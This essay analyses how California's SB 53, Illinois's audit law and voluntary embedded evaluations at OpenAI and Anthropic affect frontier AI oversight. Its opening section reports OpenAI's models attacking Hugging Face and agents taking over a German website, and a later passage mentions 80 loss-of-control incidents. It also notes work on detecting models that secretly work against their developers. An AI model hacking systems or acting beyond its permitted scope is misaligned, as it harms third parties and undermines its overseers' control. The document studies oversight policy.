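SB 53's reporting duty didn't cover the most serious known incident of its first year, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. The state said the attack didn't meet the threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and it also counts harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and isn't something an evaluation was designed to elicit.

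OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, but this is weak evidence that voluntary disclosure survives alongside a mandate, because OpenAI had little chance of keeping the incident quiet. Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, KQED reports. In September Reuters linked OpenAI to a less visible incident in May, previously undisclosed, in which its agents had taken over a German website. According to Mission Local, which published Pho's article, SB 53 didn't cover this incident either, or others involving Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI may not have known about the May incident at first, so the delay doesn't prove that it withheld anything, but it does suggest that we can't rely on voluntary reports for incidents that outsiders haven't noticed.

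Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), refers to California's laws in general and doesn't mention SB 53. Bonta said his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*. SB 53 might apply to the July incident if OpenAI's testing departed from its published framework, since a developer can break its framework without causing a reportable incident. The state doesn't appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

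In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models for serious incidents during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity. OpenAI was already spending heavily on such measures, which it said had caused "great cost and delays" to its research (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Extending the law would impose similar costs on its competitors and make OpenAI's own promises to do this work more believable, and both could have motivated the request.

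KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws called on the leading developers in September to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with third parties to verify it. They described the pact as an addition to legislation, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They evidently didn't expect their mandates to make voluntary commitments unnecessary.

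### Developers below the thresholds

SB 53 is less strict with smaller developers but doesn't exempt all of them. The table groups developers by the law's thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in revenue.

| | Above both thresholds | Above the training threshold only | Below the training threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Required | Not required | Not required |
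| Publish a report on a new model | Basic facts and risk assessments | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Not required |
| Report critical incidents | Required | Required | Not covered |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | Banned | Banned | Not covered |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | None specified | None |

A developer in the middle column has duties under SB 53, but the penalty clause names only large developers. If it voluntarily publishes a framework and then ignores it, the state has no obvious way to fine it under SB 53. The law therefore adds less credibility to its promises than to a large competitor's. It could respond by publishing nothing, as some small German companies seem to have done when larger ones had to disclose more. It could instead copy a published framework with little effort to reassure customers, especially if it expects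 to pass $500 million soon. It is unclear which response is more common, partly because very few companies are in this position. When SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the training threshold.

Stricter rules could change this group's position. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" around established companies if they eventually applied to smaller ones. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that large companies could absorb compliance costs but early-stage companies often couldn't. The revenue threshold protects small developers for now, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

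### Other causes of the changes since January 2026

It would be hard to isolate the effect of SB 53 even by carefully comparing frameworks from 2025 and 2026. The EU's duties began five months before it and became enforceable seven months after it, and OpenAI wrote one document for both. New York's later start date doesn't help much, because its law covers the same developers, who were already following California's. Competition made some promises harder to keep, while the incidents of summer 2026 gave companies strong reasons to announce new safeguards. The Future of Life Institute warned, according to KQED, that many leading developers were quietly walking back their safety commitments. That is consistent with regulation crowding out voluntary commitments, but OpenAI was already loosening its own before SB 53 became law.

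So far, the new laws have most clearly affected the documents developers write. Two leading developers wrote compliance frameworks that they probably wouldn't have written in that form without the laws, and one of those frameworks covers a risk that the company's voluntary policy had stopped tracking. To find out whether the companies also test their models more thoroughly as a result, researchers could count the promises in each framework that an outsider could check, as Democracy Reporting International did with the disinformation code, and then look for evidence that developers kept them. They would need to include the voluntary documents, because some promises may only have moved from one document to another.

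From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of reports from employees. Both will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may show how many problems developers reported without identifying the developers.

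## Compulsory and voluntary audits of frontier AI developers

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor to check whether it followed its own safety framework. State summaries of incidents won't show this for any particular developer. Some developers have begun to voluntarily let evaluators work inside their offices, and may give them more access than the Illinois auditors will get. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois law, so we can only predict whether these audits will add to the voluntary work or replace some of it.

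### Outside evaluation by agreement

The non-profit evaluator METR's published list of its work shows how much outside scrutiny some developers already accept voluntarily. Between January and early November 2026, METR tested two models before release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also published four reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models, and helped to test the systems both companies use to catch misbehaviour by their own AI agents. Each test of these systems took three weeks and found new vulnerabilities.

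For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report, saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on evidence that the public can't see. It also published its original review next to the updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

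Government bodies test models too. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. A few developers have let such institutes read a model's written reasoning and internal company documents. But at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators could only use a model as an ordinary customer would. They usually assessed it once and rarely looked at how the company managed risk. Developers sometimes didn't name the evaluators, which made it hard to ask how thorough they had been.

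### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that "embedded" evaluators could observe a model's training, speak to staff and investigate why something went wrong.

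The companies and evaluators then disagreed about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared reports would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

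Anthropic's agreement with METR appears to be the most generous so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

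Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in that tier. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

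OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

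The assessors' access falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mother Jones isn't a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme doesn't meet the pledge, but he welcomes it because nobody was forcing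 OpenAI to run it, and he considers the assessors credible and their projects valuable.

OpenAI was under no legal obligation, but it was under heavy pressure. ITPro reports that California sued it at about the time of the announcement, and that the attorney general said 80 incidents had shown a "loss of control". OpenAI might therefore have wanted to strengthen its position in court, reassure customers or weaken the demand for stricter laws. These motives matter for predicting what it will do once outside checks are compulsory.

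Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. A contract that guarantees interviews is less useful if staff are afraid to answer honestly.

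### What the Illinois audit checks

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. California's legislators had removed a similar audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that New York's final law doesn't require an audit either.

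The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to have annual audits from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as such, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which largely repeats California's rules on safety frameworks, reports on new models, risks from internal use and false statements. The duties to report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns are in other sections, so the audit doesn't have to cover them. This settles the disagreement between law firms about the audit's scope in favour of the narrower reading.

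The act doesn't specify how safe a model must be, so the audit mainly checks whether a developer kept its own promises. Suppose one developer promises that outside biologists will spend at least 200 hours testing each new model, but they spend only 150. The auditor has to report this if it is a material deviation. A second developer promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate", decides that consulting them is never appropriate, and consults nobody. The auditor may well conclude that the second developer complied, although the first tested its model far more thoroughly.

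By assessing internal controls and senior staff, the auditor could find, for example, that product managers ignore the safety team's careful rules. But the auditor's recommendations only have to concern compliance, so an auditor who thinks the framework itself is too weak has no duty to say so.

If a developer writes in its framework that METR will review every risk report, the auditor will have to check whether METR did. The compulsory audit could therefore make promises of voluntary evaluation more credible, but it also gives developers a reason not to make them.

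### Independence, publication and penalties

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results. The act doesn't specify whether a "financial interest" includes selling other services to the developer, as Accenture does, and it doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client. An auditor who writes a harsh report will still be paid but may not be hired again. Random assignment of auditors addressed this problem in Gujarat.

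Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make them read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act gives state officials a right only to the redacted version. However, it also exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public-records disclosure, so the Illinois General Assembly apparently expected officials to obtain some.

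The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, publish the required documents or follow the developer's own framework. A negative audit isn't itself a violation, but it could give the attorney general evidence of one. The act doesn't penalize auditors for careless work.

The Illinois audit and the new voluntary programmes differ in several ways.

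| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | A specific topic for each assessor, such as monitoring | Compliance with the developer's framework and related duties |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, with some exclusions | Varies, with limits set by OpenAI | Whatever is reasonably necessary for the audit |
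| Publication | METR decides, subject to narrow redactions | Reports to follow, with confidential material redacted | The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report |
| Legal duty | No | No | Yes |

### Arguments for and against the mandate

The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, argued that the state should act "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. A more specific argument for compulsion is that the companies that volunteer may not be the ones that most need auditing. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some developers pay for audits, the responsible ones bear the cost while the public remains exposed to the weakest. All the work for developers on METR's 2026 list concerned Anthropic or OpenAI. A law that covers other large developers could add considerable scrutiny even if these two did slightly less voluntarily.

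Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, while Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the audit requirements "all liability and no standards." The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI auditors, unlike accountants, have few such standards. This lack of standards is a serious objection to asking an auditor whether a model is safe, but a weaker one when the auditor only has to establish whether a company ran the tests it promised.

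The case for relying on voluntary agreements is stronger than it was before autumn 2026. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access about a month after its pledge, while legislators would have struggled to write a rule that specified such access without exposing trade secrets. A developer and its auditor can also change an agreement quickly when they find a better method. But the developer can let the agreement expire, and it decides how much access to offer and to whom. It can also deliver less than it promised, as OpenAI did when its programme turned out to be much narrower than what Altman had pledged two months earlier.

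Some developers want stricter requirements than Illinois imposes. The Decoder reports that Amodei called in June for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The tests would examine the model itself, so a developer couldn't pass them by writing a framework that is easy to follow.

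### Other routes to outside checks

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC. OpenAI says that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this may be true, but notes that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. A weak industry-wide agreement can thus let a company claim that it has met an easier standard.

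California legislators have considered two other approaches. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state. Registration would help outsiders see who does the audits and could make it easier to exclude bad auditors, but wouldn't by itself create demand for audits. SB 813 proposed letting developers choose to have private, state-recognised bodies verify their safety, with some effect on their liability if they were later sued. The effect on liability would reward developers who volunteered.

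Federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit. SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that Illinois has designated as equivalent, provided it requires independent audits at least substantially as strict as those in Illinois. A federal bill such as the FRONTIER Act would have to meet that standard and become law before a developer could use it instead. Latham & Watkins describe a voluntary government review of new models that President Trump set up by executive order in June, but it doesn't seem to qualify as it stands.

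### Assurance levels and liability protection

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show outsiders how thorough an audit was. They recommend the first level, which matches the best practice at the end of 2025, as a baseline for frontier AI generally. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits to reach that level.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at this level get more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and assess risks across the whole company. They also want developers to help pay for research and pilot projects that would make the top two levels feasible.

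An Illinois audit resembles the second level of this scale in its access to internal records and its assessment of senior staff, but its subject is much narrower. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company with industry best practice as well as its own policies. They also want audits to cover harms such as emotional dependence on AI systems, which the California, New York and Illinois laws all leave out of their definitions of catastrophic risk.

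Legislators could encourage voluntary audits by protecting audited developers from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, but they warn against creating a gap in liability. They want the protection to depend on auditors following established best practices. Protecting developers could also create such a gap if a shallow audit were enough to qualify.

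Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of an undetected problem that would cost it $100 million in lawsuits. A shallow audit costs $1 million and finds 10% of such problems, while a deep one costs $10 million and finds 60%. The developer can fix whatever an auditor finds at no extra cost. The table shows the developer's expected costs in millions of dollars.

| | No audit | Shallow audit | Deep audit |
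|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem remains | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| Expected cost with full liability | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Expected cost if any audit removes liability | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Expected cost if only a deep audit removes liability | 20 | 19 | 10 |

With full liability, the developer chooses the deep audit. If any audit removes liability, the developer chooses the shallow one, and the chance of a remaining problem more than doubles. If only a deep audit removes liability, the developer still chooses it, but has no reason to go deeper than the law requires, and the victims of any remaining problem still can't recover their losses. SB 315 doesn't offer protection from liability in exchange for an audit. It creates no new right for individuals to sue, but preserves their rights under other laws.

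### Predictions for Illinois

Researchers will have no clean control group because, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues, the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice. Companies also knew about the Illinois audit when they negotiated their embedded programmes. The best baseline is probably 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the incidents of summer 2026 would confound any comparison with it. It will therefore be easier to check whether the predictions below come true than whether the law was the cause.

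**Deeper voluntary evaluations will probably continue.** An auditor who checks compliance can't tell a developer whether its next model could help someone build a weapon, so the developer still has a reason to ask METR or a government institute to test it. Readers of the developer's reports on new models could also see if it suddenly stopped these evaluations.

This prediction could fail if customers and politicians decide that the compulsory audit is enough. Programmes that companies started under pressure would be the most vulnerable, and OpenAI's looks more vulnerable than long-standing pre-release tests. Researchers could track METR's list and the developers' reports on new models each year. They should count the evaluations and record how many weeks each one lasted, what the evaluators could see and who controlled publication.

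If these measures fall at Anthropic and OpenAI but rise at developers that had done little, the law may have crowded out some voluntary work while increasing scrutiny overall. That would resemble what happened to corporate giving in India.

**Evaluators are scarce, and some will move to compliance work, at least at first.** Latham & Watkins expects few candidate auditors to meet the act's requirements. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence, so audit firms will probably hire some of the specialists who now do voluntary evaluations.

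Suppose 100 specialists work on voluntary evaluations, and eight developers each need a team of five for their compulsory annual audit. If every team member has to be a specialist and works on nothing else, 40 people leave voluntary work. If accountants and computer security auditors can fill three places on each team, only 16 leave. If 20 new specialists have also joined the field by then, 104 are available for voluntary evaluations, four more than before.

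The prediction would therefore fail if supply grew fast enough or if most of the audit needed only ordinary auditing skills. Money is available for growth, but training good evaluators may take longer than raising the money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

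The act provides unusually good data on this question, because each audit report must list the people involved. If developers don't redact the names, researchers can see how many of those people had previously done voluntary evaluations. Researchers could also ask evaluators how many requests they turn down and how long developers wait. Longer waits alone wouldn't answer the question, since developers may be releasing more models.

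**Audits will probably lead companies to make their frameworks vaguer about uncertain situations.** The promises in these frameworks are already binding in California, but outsiders rarely learn when a company breaks one. An auditor with access to internal records is much more likely to notice.

Suppose a discovered breach costs a developer $30 million, and a precise promise brings in $2 million more business than a vague one. An audit raises the chance of discovering a breach from 10% to 60%. If a promise has a 5% chance of being breached, the audit raises its expected cost from $0.15 million to $0.9 million, which is still less than $2 million, so the developer keeps it. If a promise about an unpredictable future has a 30% chance of being breached, its expected cost rises from $0.9 million to $5.4 million, so the developer replaces it with a vague one.

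Experience with the disinformation code suggests that companies make such changes before audits start, so 2027 is the year to look for them. Auditors could reverse the trend by refusing to certify compliance with wording too vague to test, or by criticising it in their published reports. They have some reason to do so, because the lead auditor must sign the results and could more easily defend a finding about a clear promise. The New York office that can write detailed rules for frameworks might also demand more precision.

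Researchers could test this by counting the checkable promises in compliance frameworks and voluntary policies each year, counting those about future risks separately. If precise promises disappear from both kinds of document before 2028, and companies cite auditing difficulties as LinkedIn did, that would be reasonably good evidence of crowding out. The evidence would be weaker if companies cited competition instead.

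**Audits above the legal minimum can remain a signal, but probably a weak one in the first few years.** A careless developer would find it difficult to reach the second assurance level, but a customer who sees that both it and a more careful competitor have been "audited" may not know the difference. India's generous companies faced a similar problem when outsiders could no longer tell whether they gave by choice.

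The signal would be stronger if parties with money at stake used it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, and that governments could require audits when they buy AI systems. If insurers and government buyers asked about the level of assurance, they could do what lenders did for small British companies. The signal would largely disappear if they accepted any audit, whatever its level of assurance, or if developers redacted so much about methods that nobody could compare audits.

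The clearest test would be to compare the insurance premiums that similar businesses pay when they use models with different levels of assurance, ideally just after one developer moves up a level. Researchers could also count how many large developers pay for more auditing than Illinois requires once the required audit becomes routine. If several keep doing so without getting better insurance terms or more sales, they probably value the findings for their own decisions, and a compulsory minimum would be less likely to displace those audits.
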